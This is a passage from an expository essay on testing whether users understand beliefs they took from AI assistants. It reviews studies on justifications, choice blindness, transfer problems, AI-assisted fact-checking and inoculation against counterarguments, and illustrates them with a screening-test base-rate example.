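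Some students also made the correct decision for bad reasons. Of those who rejected the invented theory, 24 objected that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other objection. Only 14 mentioned a factual error in the theory. Tao and colleagues point out that a student who rejects evidence because it contradicts their hypothesis would also reject good evidence. The tester therefore has to grade the reason separately from the decision.

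Short answers are harder to judge. One student might write "not really necessary" after careful thought, while another pastes the same three words under every suggestion. Telling the two students apart requires a further question.

### Counting reasons

Political scientists have a quicker method that needs no follow-up questions. Cappella, Price and Nir (2002), in *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*, counted the relevant reasons people could give for their own opinion and those they thought their opponents might have. According to the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Argument repertoire* entry, respondents first said whether they viewed each of the two main American parties favourably or unfavourably. They then answered four open questions about why they felt that way about each party and why other people might feel the opposite.

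Each relevant reason earned one point, and a reason was relevant if people in public debate recognised it as plausible. Saying that one liked Republicans, or knew some, earned nothing. The researchers did not check whether the reasons were true. They built on the work of the psychologist Deanna Kuhn but, unlike her, did not look for real evidence for each reason or a way of settling the conflict between the two sides. Kuhn had needed face-to-face interviews with a series of probing questions to get even a little evidence from people.

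Cappella and colleagues found the count reliable. High scorers had more education and political knowledge, followed the news more closely and talked about politics more often. They were also more likely to attend online discussion groups during the 2000 presidential campaign and to speak up in them. These findings are decent evidence that the count measures political involvement, but weaker evidence that high scorers understood their opinions, since people who enjoy debating pick up arguments whether or not they can explain them.

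The method works poorly for a belief about the screening test. The belief rests on one argument with several steps, so a user who gives that argument perfectly would earn one point, while a user who wrote "the disease is rare, tests make mistakes, doctors often order a second test" would earn three. Scoring would also have to take accuracy into account, which the method ignores, because some reasons a user might give are wrong.

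It is still worth asking users about the opposing view, in this case why somebody might think the result is probably true. A good answer is that the test catches nine in ten people who are ill. A user who can give this answer and explain why it doesn't settle the matter understands why the mistake is tempting.

Research on political opinions also gives some support for asking for steps instead of a list. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 experiment by Philip Fernbach and others in which people explained step by step how a policy would work. Unlike listing reasons for their position, this reduced the illusion of understanding and made their views less extreme. People can list reasons by rehearsing what they already think, but a step-by-step explanation tends to reveal any step they are missing.

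### An AI examiner for 247 students

The most thorough format is an oral examination, in which each question depends on the previous answer. Until recently, it took too much staff time to use with large groups. Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026), in *Explain Your Code*, automated it for an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Students could use AI to write their programs but then had to explain them to an AI examiner in typed answers. Over three exercises, 247 students took 546 examinations.

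Each sitting had three questions in 16 minutes, and the clock stopped while the model prepared the next question. The student sat at a locked-down computer with the submitted code on one side of the screen and the dialogue on the other. Before each exercise, the system generated a pool of topics, and staff removed about 15% of them, including any that a student could handle just by reading the assignment. The examiner then used a topic and the student's own program to write a question that named particular functions and lines. The examiner could also ask what would happen if the input or the code were different.

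The examiner scored the student's understanding from 1 to 5 after every answer. A 5 meant the student explained what the code did and why, in terms specific to that program. A 3 meant the student described what the code did but not why, and a 1 meant the student could not explain the code or contradicted it. The first question was of medium difficulty. A score of 4 or more made the next question harder, and 2.5 or less made it easier.

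In one exam, the examiner asked why a student's program did not print its output inside a signal handler, a function that runs when the system interrupts the program. The student gave sensible practical reasons but missed the main one, that printing from there is unsafe. The answer scored 3, so the next question stayed at medium difficulty. The student scored 4 on that question, about what a reset function cleared, then moved up to a hard question about the order of the output and scored 5.

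Two further AI agents did the final marking. A code reviewer read the program but not the examination. A grader read the examination and rescored every answer, but saw only the lines of code that the examiner had quoted. A single agent that saw everything might have marked an explanation too generously because the code was clean, or the code too generously because the explanation was fluent. A fixed formula then combined the two marks, giving the examination 75% of the weight.

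On the third exercise, 216 students submitted a program and took the examination. Their examination scores had almost no correlation with the quality of their code (−0.07, 95% interval −0.21 to 0.06), but did correlate with their grade average across the degree (0.42, 95% interval 0.29 to 0.52). Code quality had almost no relation to grade average. The course's automatic tests also could not distinguish students on the two exercises that had them, since the median score was 100 out of 100.

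When students may use AI, good code is probably weak evidence about the student who submits it. Code-quality scores were bunched together, which weakens any correlation, but they were not just noise, because students who did well on one exercise tended to do well on the next. The link with grades is harder to interpret, because both understanding and being good at examinations would produce it. Students who typed more also scored higher, although controlling for this removed only a small part of the link on the third exercise. No human examiner marked the same students, so we don't know whether a teacher would have agreed with the scores.

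### Examining a belief instead of a program

Examining a student on a program is easy because the program shows what the student did but not why, so the examiner can leave it on the screen. A chat about a screening test contains the reasons, so the user must not see it, and the examiner needs something else to ask about. The best replacement is probably the user's own first explanation. If the user wrote "because the disease is rare", the examiner can quote those words and ask how rarity produces false results.

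The examiner would still need the transcript to know which steps the assistant went through and which figures it supplied, but the person or model marking the answers should not see it. A marker who has just read the assistant's full account can easily read steps into a user's half-sentence that the user never stated. Tao and colleagues guarded against this when sorting their students' justifications. The lead analyst first read only the justifications, then looked up the proposals and the AI's suggestions, and finally went back to check whether any students had been credited with understanding they hadn't expressed.

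The marker needs to compare the answers with something other than the assistant's argument, because otherwise a user who faithfully reproduced a bad argument would get full marks. For the screening result, a statistician could write an answer key in advance, listing the necessary steps and the different correct ways of putting them. Controversial political opinions have no such key, so the marker can check the facts and logic of each reason but cannot mark the conclusion.

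A second marker could compare the answer with the transcript and note which phrases and steps the user took from the assistant. Copying should not lower the score, though heavy copying is a reason to ask another question. Sarne and colleagues similarly kept the question of whether a student seemed to have written the code out of the grade. One student whose code looked machine-made explained it well and scored 92 for the examination.

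Finally, the students were working for a grade on programs they had handed in themselves. A user who chatted for two minutes has less at stake and less to remember. A tester can expect at most about one explanation and answers to two or three follow-up questions, and it helps to pay for good answers, as Cruces and colleagues did. The user may also have known the reasons already, so the tester still needs the written answers from before the conversation and a comparison group.

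### Fluent reasons for choices nobody made

Asking users to justify a belief assumes that the reasons they write down are related to it, and there is good evidence that sometimes they aren't. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 study by Petter Johansson and others in which people looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the face they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers then showed them what appeared to be the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In some of these trials, the researchers had secretly swapped the photographs, so people were looking at the face they had turned down.

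People usually didn't notice when the face they had chosen was swapped for one they had rejected, and they explained why they preferred the rejected face. Psychologists call this choice blindness. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity, emotion or complexity. A marker who rewarded confident, detailed answers would have given both kinds similar scores.

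People can also be wrong about why they made choices they really did make. *Stranger than Fiction* recounts an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Confabulation is giving an answer without knowing the real one and without meaning to deceive. A user who accepted the assistant's verdict because the assistant sounded knowledgeable might just as sincerely say the statistics convinced them.

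Later work suggests that people are somewhat harder to fool. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate 20 faces on a ten-point scale and then justify some of their ratings, three of which the researchers had shifted by three points. Participants missed about 41% of the changes. But when they learned that some ratings had been false and tried to recall their own, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of cases, so they had defended altered ratings without adopting them. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* argues that many participants notice the swap and say nothing, and that others accept it because they only vaguely remember what they chose.

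These experiments show that people are poor at identifying what caused their choices. This is a serious problem for using the justification test to find out what changed a user's mind, and a smaller problem for another use of the test. Even if a user explains the false positives correctly, the tester can't conclude that this explanation changed the user's mind. Experiments that remove the evidence or change the label are a much better way to find out.

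But the test mainly measures whether the user can explain why the belief is true, and made-up explanations are harder to catch when there is no correct one to compare them with. Any fluent reason for preferring a face will pass, while a user who makes up a reason why most positive results are false will usually get it wrong. A user who took the belief on trust and worked out the reason only when the tester asked now understands the belief, even if understanding had nothing to do with accepting it. The objection still applies fully to matters of taste and to many political opinions, where a well-read person can find a respectable reason for almost anything.

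Choice blindness also suggests some precautions. The tester should ask users what they believe instead of telling them, because people go along with false reminders. Users should be able to answer "I don't know" or "I took the assistant's word for it" without embarrassment. Markers should ignore how confident or polished an answer sounds.

### Reasons people cannot put into words

A written test can also fail a user who does understand, like the victim of stalking in Sliwa's example. A more ordinary case is a patient who sees why the result is doubtful but writes badly or has to write in a second language. Any written test will also favour people with practice at writing. Among Cruces and colleagues' participants who never had the assistant, those with more education scored 0.30 standard deviations higher on the follow-up, and some of that gap may come from skill with words.

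Sarne and colleagues let students choose between Hebrew and English. Forgetting an exact name, or answering correctly in more general terms, never lowered a score below 4. A short correct answer got at least a 3, and the grader had to give students the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous answers. All of these rules would also work for grading how users justify their beliefs.

Follow-up questions can reduce both kinds of error, but they can also teach the user. Li and colleagues had people reflect before a group discussion by asking for their current view, what they knew, what they did not know, what they were merely assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Asking users to separate what they know from what they assume is very useful in a test, but it may start them thinking about the reasons for the first time, so their first answer needs a separate score.

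| Follow-up question | Mistake it makes less likely |
|---|---|
| "Can you say more about how that leads to your answer?" (to everyone, once, in the same words) | Failing a user who was only being brief; passing one who gave only a label such as "base rate" |
| "You can use numbers or a drawing if that is easier." | Failing a user who understands but lacks the words |
| "Which parts could you work out yourself, and which are you taking from the assistant?" | Treating facts taken on trust as reasons the user has grasped |
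| "What would have to be different for the result to be probably true?" | Passing a user who has memorised the explanation |
| "If the reason you gave turned out to be wrong, how sure would you still be?" | Mistaking a reason made up afterwards for one that supports the belief |

The last question is the weakest because it asks people to predict their own thinking, and the stockings experiment suggests they do this badly. A tester learns more by giving them an actual objection and seeing how their confidence changes.

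### Two answers about the screening test

Suppose the assistant had written that a low base rate (another name for prevalence) makes most positive results false positives, and had then worked through the count of 1,000 people. One user, asked to explain the result to a friend, writes: "It's the low base rate. When the base rate is low, most positives are false positives."

Everything in this answer is true and it sounds expert, but it deserves at most a 3 on Sarne and colleagues' scale because it repeats the conclusion and names the reason without connecting them. When asked how the low base rate leads to the conclusion, the user incorrectly says that the test is less accurate for rare diseases. The test catches 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 9% of healthy ones, however rare the disease is.

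The tester asks what would have to be different, and the user suggests a better test. This could be a good answer, so the tester asks how the test should be better. The user says it should catch everyone who has the disease. Such a test would find ten ill people in 1,000 instead of nine, but it would still produce 89 false positives, so about 90% of positive results would still be false. The user has not seen that the problem is healthy people testing positive.

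Another user writes: "Nearly everyone who takes the test is fine. It gets maybe one in ten of them wrong, and one in ten of nearly everybody is a lot more people than the few who are really ill." This answer gets a 5 because the user has reconstructed every step of the argument, even though they use no technical terms and get the false-positive rate slightly wrong.

The user's answers to the follow-up questions confirm this. The user says that the result would be more worrying for someone who had gone to the doctor because they already felt ill. The user got the one-in-ten figure from the assistant and doesn't know whether it is right. Admitting this does not count against the user, because a patient can't work out a test's error rate by reasoning alone.

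A user could have recited the assistant's count of 1,000 people word for word from memory and earned the same 5 for the first answer. Only the question about what would have to be different had much chance of revealing this, because the assistant had not already answered it.

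## Setting new problems that the belief alone cannot answer

Reciting the count of 1,000 people doesn't help a user if the numbers change. A good transfer problem therefore describes a case in which the reasons for the belief lead to the right answer but the belief alone leads to a wrong one.

### Building a problem

The tester first writes down the reason for the belief without mentioning the disease. For the screening result, the reason might be that false alarms can outnumber true ones when the thing being looked for is rare, even with a good detector. The tester then changes a fact that the reason depends on, in this case how common the disease is. Suppose a clinic gives the same test only to people with certain symptoms, half of whom have the disease. Of 1,000 such people, 500 are ill, and 450 of those test positive. Of the 500 healthy people, another 45 test positive. So 450 of the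 495 positive results are true, or about 91%, and a user who has memorised "positives are usually false" gets the answer wrong.

Before using the problem, the tester should work out what people who understand nothing would say. This problem has a serious flaw because someone who has never spoken to the assistant may well say 90%, since the test catches 90% of ill people, and that is too close to the correct answer of 91% to mark as wrong. Most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists gave an answer like this to the original question, and they would pass the new one by making the same mistake.

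Changing the prevalence to 20% fixes this. There are then 180 true positives and 72 false ones, so 71% of positive results are true. The tester can now distinguish between users who repeat the belief, users who say 90%, and users who have counted both the ill and the healthy.

Nothing else in the problem should affect the answer. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) gives an example without arithmetic. The rule to learn is that a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied. In the practice problem, the claim is that a sports drink helps adults who don't exercise regularly, but the only trial was in trained athletes. In the test problem, the claim is that an app helps adults read in a second language, but the only trial was in children. Both trials are randomised and measure the right outcome, so their only fault is that they studied the wrong people.

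The correct response to both claims is that the evidence is insufficient, but a user could also give that response out of general suspicion. Trattner therefore writes other versions in which the evidence supports or contradicts the claim, and averages the scores for the three kinds of claim, so anyone who always gives the same response scores one third. In Trattner's simulation, extra caution without any learning lowered accuracy by 9.8 points on well-supported claims and raised it by 4.3 points on each of the other two kinds. The screening problems need a similar mix, with some cases where most positives are true and some where most are false.

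One problem can also contain hints to the answer of another. When Shen and Tamkin (2026) piloted a programming quiz for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, they saw participants scroll back and forth between questions to work out the answers, so they moved the questions onto separate pages so that no page contained hints for another.

### Check-requiring tasks

Trattner calls a task "copyable" if people can get it right by copying a correct verdict from the assistant. The question "Is this positive result probably true?" is copyable. A "check-requiring" task is one people cannot answer correctly without examining the evidence themselves, even when the assistant's verdict is right. Trattner's main example is the flip question, which lists several changes to how the evidence was obtained and asks which of them would change the right answer.

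For the screening test, the question could be which of these changes would make a positive result more likely to be true than false:

| Change | Chance that a positive result is true |
|---|---|
| The clinic screens 10,000 people instead of 1,000 | 9% |
| The test catches every ill person instead of 90% | 10% |
| 2% of the people screened have the disease instead of 1% | 17% |
| The clinic tests only people with symptoms, half of whom have the disease | 91% |

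The assistant's verdict, "probably false", does not help the user choose. Users who blame missed cases will be drawn to the better test. The rise from 1% to 2% changes the right fact, but by too little. A user who remembers only that rarity matters could still pick the bigger change, and one who guesses has a one in four chance of being right. The tester should therefore also ask for a reason.

Trattner proposed these tasks mainly for teaching. The theory predicts that people who have to check the evidence during practice will judge new claims better months later, because they learn mainly from the checks they make. So far Trattner has only simulated this, and a simulation can't show that people learn this way. A tester can use the distinction even if the theory is wrong. But flip questions asked during a conversation would teach the user if the theory is right, so the tester should ask them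 after the conversation ends.

### Near, intermediate and far transfer

A new problem can differ from the original in many ways. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), the psychologists Barnett and Ceci blamed a century of confused argument about transfer on researchers' failure to specify these differences. They described nine dimensions along which a new task can be near to or far from what a person learned. *A Special Issue Introduction*, on educational uses of cognitive psychology, lists the six that concern context: the field of knowledge, the physical setting, the time elapsed, the purpose of the task, whether people work alone or together, and the format. The other three concern what the person has to carry over, such as a surface detail or a general principle.

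Calling a problem "far" therefore means little unless the tester says in what respect it is far. In *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits*, Opitz and Kubik (2024) taught people an invented language from example sentences and then had them judge whether new sentences were grammatical. They call this far transfer because people had to apply abstract rules to new material. But the new sentences were in the same language, so someone who cared mainly about subject matter might call it near transfer.

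A workable scheme for beliefs acquired from AI has three kinds of problem. A near problem keeps the subject but changes the facts. An intermediate problem changes the subject too. A far problem also changes how the question is put, so users have to notice for themselves that the same reason applies.

| Distance | Problem | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | The clinic uses the same test on patients with symptoms, half of whom are ill. | 450 of 495 positives are true (91%) |
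| Intermediate | A rescue centre tests 1,000 dogs for a parasite that 200 of them have. The test has the same error rates as before. | 180 of 252 positives are true (71%) |
| Far | A bank's software flags 80% of fraudulent card payments and 5% of honest ones. It checks 1,000 payments made with leaked card numbers, and 100 of them are fraudulent. Are most of the flagged payments fraud? | Yes, 80 of 125 (64%) |

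The fraud problem needs a second problem alongside it, because someone who always trusts the software will also answer yes. The second could describe an ordinary day on which the bank processes 10,000 payments, ten of them fraudulent. The software flags eight of those and about 500 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are right. A user who has memorised that alerts are usually false will get only the ordinary day right, while a user who trusts the software will get only the leaked cards right. To get both right without guessing, a user has to compare the number of true alerts with the number of false ones.

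Near and intermediate problems are the fairest test of whether someone understands a particular belief. Hills's list requires people to draw similar conclusions from similar reasons, and a patient can do that without recognizing that a bank has the same problem as a clinic. Success on the fraud problems is good evidence of understanding, but failure is only weak evidence that someone lacks it.

### Four weeks of judging fake news

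Researchers have mostly used new problems to test whether AI teaches a general skill, such as spotting fake news, rather than whether people understood the reasons for one belief. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues followed 67 British and American adults through three sessions, at weeks 0, 2 and 4. Participants judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or AI-generated fakes.

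In each session, participants judged four items alone and then discussed them with GPT-4o, which could search the web and tried to change their minds if they were wrong. They then judged the same items again, followed by four new ones without the AI.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same items, after talking to the AI compared with before | +21.3 points on average |
| Items at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (95% interval −15.3 to +1.7) |
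| New items straight after using the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |

The AI improved accuracy in every session, by 22.4, 15.3 and 26.1 points, but participants could copy its answers because it had just told them what to think about the same items. Accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill, and it showed no detectable gain. Accuracy on new items fell straight after participants used the AI, almost entirely because they took fakes to be real.

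This study can't show that the AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group judging the same kinds of items over the four weeks without the AI. Participants may have been bored by the third 40-minute session, or the items in week 4 may have been harder, a real risk with only four new items per session. Rani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that fatigue or short-term dependence on the AI may explain the fall, since accuracy partly recovered between sessions. The lack of a comparison group also weakens the finding that people didn't improve, because harder items could have hidden a modest gain.

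The test may also have failed to measure what people did learn. One participant, who at first thought the AI had taught them nothing, wrote in week 4 that it had taught them to compare many credible sources. This is good advice, but it is hard to apply to a headline and a picture without looking anything up. In a small trial before the study, GPT-4o itself got every item right with web search and the picture, but only 43% with the picture alone.

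### The Althea experiment

In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with comparison groups, using a fact-checking system they built, also called Althea. They randomly assigned 640 Americans to get a verdict with supporting evidence from the system, explore the evidence with its guidance, or read unrelated news. They later recruited another 321 people to check claims themselves, using whatever websites and tools they normally would. About ten days after their first session, those who returned judged five claims new to every group, without using Althea. All groups except the self-searchers also rejudged five claims from the first session.

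| Group | Correct in the first session | Repeated claims ten days later | New claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Althea's verdict with evidence | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Exploration with Althea | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| Own search | 73.2% | Not asked | 77.1% |

On new claims, people who had used Althea did no better than people who had read unrelated news, so whatever they had learned about particular claims did not help with others. They also did no detectably worse, which is a reason to doubt that AI assistance in itself damages people's judgement, although one session may not be enough for damage to appear. Without the group who read unrelated news, the fall from 84% to about 60% might have looked like a loss of skill.

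The self-searchers' lead is harder to interpret. They joined separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to search or Althea, and only 45.8% of the self-searchers came back, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. They worked without Althea in both sessions, whereas Althea users had to switch to working alone. The self-searchers could also have used a chatbot in the first session, because the instructions allowed any tool. Still, a lead of about 16 points is large enough to justify a randomised comparison with search.

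Neither study used transfer problems in the strict sense. The reason one claim about public health is false may have no bearing on a claim about diplomacy. The results suggest that correcting a few false beliefs doesn't make people better fact-checkers, but they don't show whether people understood the corrections. Testing that would have required new claims that were wrong for the same reasons as the old ones.

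### Developers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin's experiment came closer to this, because their quiz tested the same seven concepts that people needed for the tasks. They recruited 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks. A random half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write correct code for both tasks.

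Immediately afterwards, everyone took a quiz without using AI. It asked them to find errors, say what pieces of code did and explain concepts. Having a working program was not enough to answer these questions. The group with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without the assistant had made more errors of their own and had to fix them.

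How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Four developers who only had it write the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Two who had it write the code and then asked how the code worked averaged 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the better scores may reflect interest or ability. Still, the results show why a tester should not assume that someone who asked for the answer doesn't understand it.

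Shen and Tamkin randomised access to the assistant, so they have much better evidence than Rani and colleagues that the AI caused the difference. But they tested only near transfer, and only within minutes. The developers also had to work as fast as they could, which encourages copying. On the other hand, Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, notes that the developers knew a quiz was coming, so people who weren't expecting one might have learned even less.

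### When AI explanations helped

AI explanations sometimes help people with new problems, and this seems to depend on how much of the thinking people do themselves. Trattner describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people judged the nutrients in meals. People learned from the AI's explanations when the AI did not also recommend an answer. When they made a choice and then saw a recommendation with an explanation, they learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right.

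Trattner also cites a study by Buçinca and others in which explanations that contrasted the right answer with a likely misconception improved people's later unaided decisions. For the screening test, such an explanation might be: "You may be thinking of 90%, but that is the share of ill people who test positive. You need the share of people testing positive who are ill."

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students with access to a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the tutor. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss, according to Trattner. In another trial it reviews, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and their skill improved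 by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect.

The most direct test of transfer from AI explanations found no overall benefit. Ai, Langer and colleagues (*Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, 2025) taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose a test that rules out about half the possible locations whatever the result. The same strategy finds a clog in a system of water pipes or a number in an ordered list, so the researchers could set problems on a completely different subject that required the same reasoning.

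In one study, everyone received feedback on their answers. 62 of them also got explanations written by language models, 42 got short explanations written by experts, and 40 got only the feedback. The groups did not differ reliably on problems about circuits, pipes or lists. Among people who did well on their first problem, those with the expert explanations did better on circuits than both other groups. This result comes from an exploratory analysis of small groups, so it only hints that shorter explanations work better.

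AI judges rated the language models' explanations highly, and on two earlier teaching tasks they preferred such explanations to templates that had helped people learn. A tester therefore can't substitute an AI's opinion of the assistant's clarity for transfer problems. The explanations came from models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models may well explain better, but only tests on people would show whether they do.

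### Reading failures and passes

Transfer often fails even after good teaching. *Promotion of knowledge transfer and retention in year 2 medical students* describes this as the problem of inert knowledge, which people have but can't apply in new situations. Users may understand why most positive screening results are false but not think of that reason when they read a problem about bank fraud. To check for this, the tester can first set the fraud problem without a hint. If the user gets it wrong, the tester can say "Think about the screening test" and ask again. A user who then succeeds probably knew the reason but had not noticed that it applied. The tester should record the two answers separately, because the user had help with the second.

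A problem can also require skills unrelated to the belief. The dog problem involves multiplying percentages, and some people who follow the argument will get the arithmetic wrong. The tester can allow for such mistakes by asking whether most positive results are true before asking for a figure. A user who counts 82 false positives instead of 72 will still correctly say that most are true. The tester can also try the problem on people who have just learned the reason from a good teacher. If half of them fail, a user's failure is weak evidence of what the assistant taught.

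Passing is ambiguous too, because a nurse or a statistics student might have been able to solve the problem before opening the chat. If 50 of 100 users pass and 40 of 100 people in a comparison group do, the assistant probably accounts for about ten of the passes, but the tester can't tell which users passed because of it.

Trattner suggests also including problems that depend on a rule nobody practised, as a further check. If the assistant's users do better on those too, they may just be trying harder or being more cautious. In the screening test, the problem about the reading app could be used for this, because the count of 1,000 people should not help anyone with it.

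## Challenging the belief with good and bad counterarguments

Psychologists often measure how firmly people hold a belief by arguing against it and recording how far their confidence falls, but this is a poor measure of understanding. A user who knows why the screening result is probably false will stay confident after a bad objection, as will a stubborn user who never followed the explanation. A good objection should lower the confidence even of a user who understands the belief.

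The tester therefore needs both kinds of objection. Sound counterarguments should lower a well-informed person's confidence, and unsound ones should not. The discrimination score is how much more a user's confidence falls after a sound counterargument than after an unsound one:

discrimination score = fall after the sound counterargument − fall after the unsound counterargument

### Three users and two objections

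Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo have each discussed the same invented patient with an AI assistant. The patient screened positive, and all three are now 90% sure that the result is a false positive. The tester shows them two objections in random order and asks how sure they are after each one. Before the second objection, the tester repeats the original facts and asks them to set aside the first.

- Sound: "You're forgetting who she is. She comes from a group in which half the people have the disease. Her positive result is therefore probably true."
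- Unsound: "You're forgetting how good the test is. It is 90% accurate, which means a 90% chance that she is ill. Her positive result is therefore probably true."

The two objections match in length, tone, confidence and conclusion. But the sound one changes the prevalence, which the answer depends on. The unsound one only repeats a figure that the assistant already included in its calculation.

| User | Fall after the sound objection | Fall after the unsound objection | Discrimination score |
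|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 60 points | 5 points | 55 |
| Ben | 2 points | 2 points | 0 |
| Cleo | 60 points | 60 points | 0 |

Ben would rank first on a measure of resistance, although he ignored a fact that overturns his belief. Ada correctly ranks first on the discrimination score, but Ben and Cleo both get zero for opposite failings. Ben would probably ignore a real warning, such as symptoms of his own, while Cleo would give up a correct belief to anyone who argued with her. Testers therefore need to report both falls in confidence beside the score. Group averages can hide the same difference. If half of a group were like Ben and half like Cleo, the average fall would be 31 points after either objection, though nobody's confidence would have fallen by close to that amount.

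Starting confidence also affects the score, since a user who begins at 40% can't fall by 60 points. Another problem is that only the sound objection contains a new fact, so a user who gives way to any new fact would score high without understanding anything. The tester can detect this with another unsound objection that also contains a new fact: "The clinic screened 10,000 people, so it found ten times as many real cases." The clinic did find ten times as many, but it also produced ten times as many false alarms.

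### McGuire's inoculation experiments

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire studied how people could learn to resist persuasion. He thought people avoid objections to their beliefs, which leaves them confident but unable to defend those beliefs, like someone raised in a germ-free environment who has no resistance to disease. He expected that hearing weak objections along with their refutations should work like a vaccine. A belief acquired from an AI may be equally unprotected if the user has heard only the assistant's side.

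McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested 168 students on health beliefs that almost everyone accepted, such as the belief that people should see a doctor at least once a year. Students read messages of about 600 words. Some messages supported the belief, some raised two objections and refuted them, and some attacked the belief with two strong objections. McGuire disguised the study as a test of analytical thinking. Afterwards, students rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale.

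| What students read | Average belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| An attack | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments, then an attack | 10.54 |
| Refuted objections, then an attack using the same objections | 12.16 |
| Refuted objections, then an attack using different objections | 9.96 |
| Refuted objections and supporting arguments, then an attack using different objections | 11.25 |

The refutations protected students almost completely against the objections they had already seen, but not at all against new ones. These students had learned replies to particular objections, which requires much less than understanding the belief. A tester should therefore read the chat first and choose objections that the assistant did not answer. If the assistant warned the user not to confuse 90% of ill people with 90% of positive results, the objection about accuracy tests only memory. Asking users which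 counterarguments they have heard elsewhere also helps, and *Just the Facts* used four questions to do this.

Protection may spread to new objections if people have time to think. McGuire's earlier studies found such protection when two days or a week passed between the refutations and the attack. McGuire suggested that people had used the time to look for their own reasons. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) reports that a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that resistance carried over to objections that nobody had refuted beforehand.

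The basic effect has held up fairly well. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 Dutch students, attacking their beliefs two to seven days after the first session. Belief fell by 1.40 points among students who had read refuted objections, 2.40 points among those who had read only supporting arguments, and 2.22 points among those who had read nothing. But the result depended on the topic. Reading refuted objections clearly helped students defend the importance of investing in education, but it had no detectable advantage over reading nothing when the topic was the benefits of antibiotics.

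The students' ratings also differed between groups before the attack, even though the researchers had asked the students to report their own beliefs regardless of what they had just read. Ada may not fully set aside one objection before reading another either, even if asked to, so the tester should measure her confidence immediately before and after each objection and randomise the order of the objections.

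These experiments do not show that resistance is good, because a perfect defence in 1961 would have protected the health beliefs whether or not they were justified. McGuire told students afterwards that he had prepared the messages as propaganda, without necessarily considering the evidence. When Fransen and colleagues piloted the original health beliefs with students, none scored high enough to count as universally accepted.

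Later researchers have paid more attention to whether people can resist misleading information without also rejecting sound information. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments in which inoculation helped people tell reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. It also cites five studies in which people learned to spot emotional manipulation but got no better at telling true from false unless they were also prompted to think about accuracy. Since recognising manipulation does not show whether a claim is true, a tester should not count "you're just trying to scare me" as a good answer to an objection that happens to be correct.

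### Weighing arguments and resisting attack

The best-known theory connecting reasons with resistance is the elaboration likelihood model. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) distinguishes two routes by which people change their minds. On the central route, people think carefully about the arguments, while on the peripheral route they rely on a simple cue, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. The model predicts that attitudes formed by the central route will last longer, predict behaviour better and resist attack better than those formed by the peripheral route.

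Petty and Cacioppo give two main reasons to expect more resistance from people who weigh arguments. These people keep comparing the arguments with what they already know, so the reasons become better connected and easier to recall when someone challenges the belief. They may also notice that they thought hard, which makes them more confident and slower to change their minds. Recalling the reasons helps a user tell a good objection from a bad one, but added confidence only makes the user harder to persuade with either. People who have weighed the arguments could therefore end up like Ada or like Ben.

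In their elaboration likelihood model, Petty and Cacioppo distinguish relatively objective thinking, which makes the strengths of good arguments and the flaws of bad ones clearer, from biased thinking, in which people's existing attitudes guide what they notice. Both take effort, but only objective thinking should raise a discrimination score. The model also counts as an argument anything a person finds relevant to the merits of the case, so people can follow the central route without having good reasons. For a teenager who smokes to impress friends, for example, a cigarette advertisement showing riders in the mountains contains an argument.

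Some evidence supports the model's predictions. Chaiken (1980) found that opinion changes lasted longer when they were caused by a message's content than by its source, though an opinion that lasts when nobody objects may not survive an attack. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking were best at resisting an advisor. This fits the model, though resisting is a mistake when the advisor is right.

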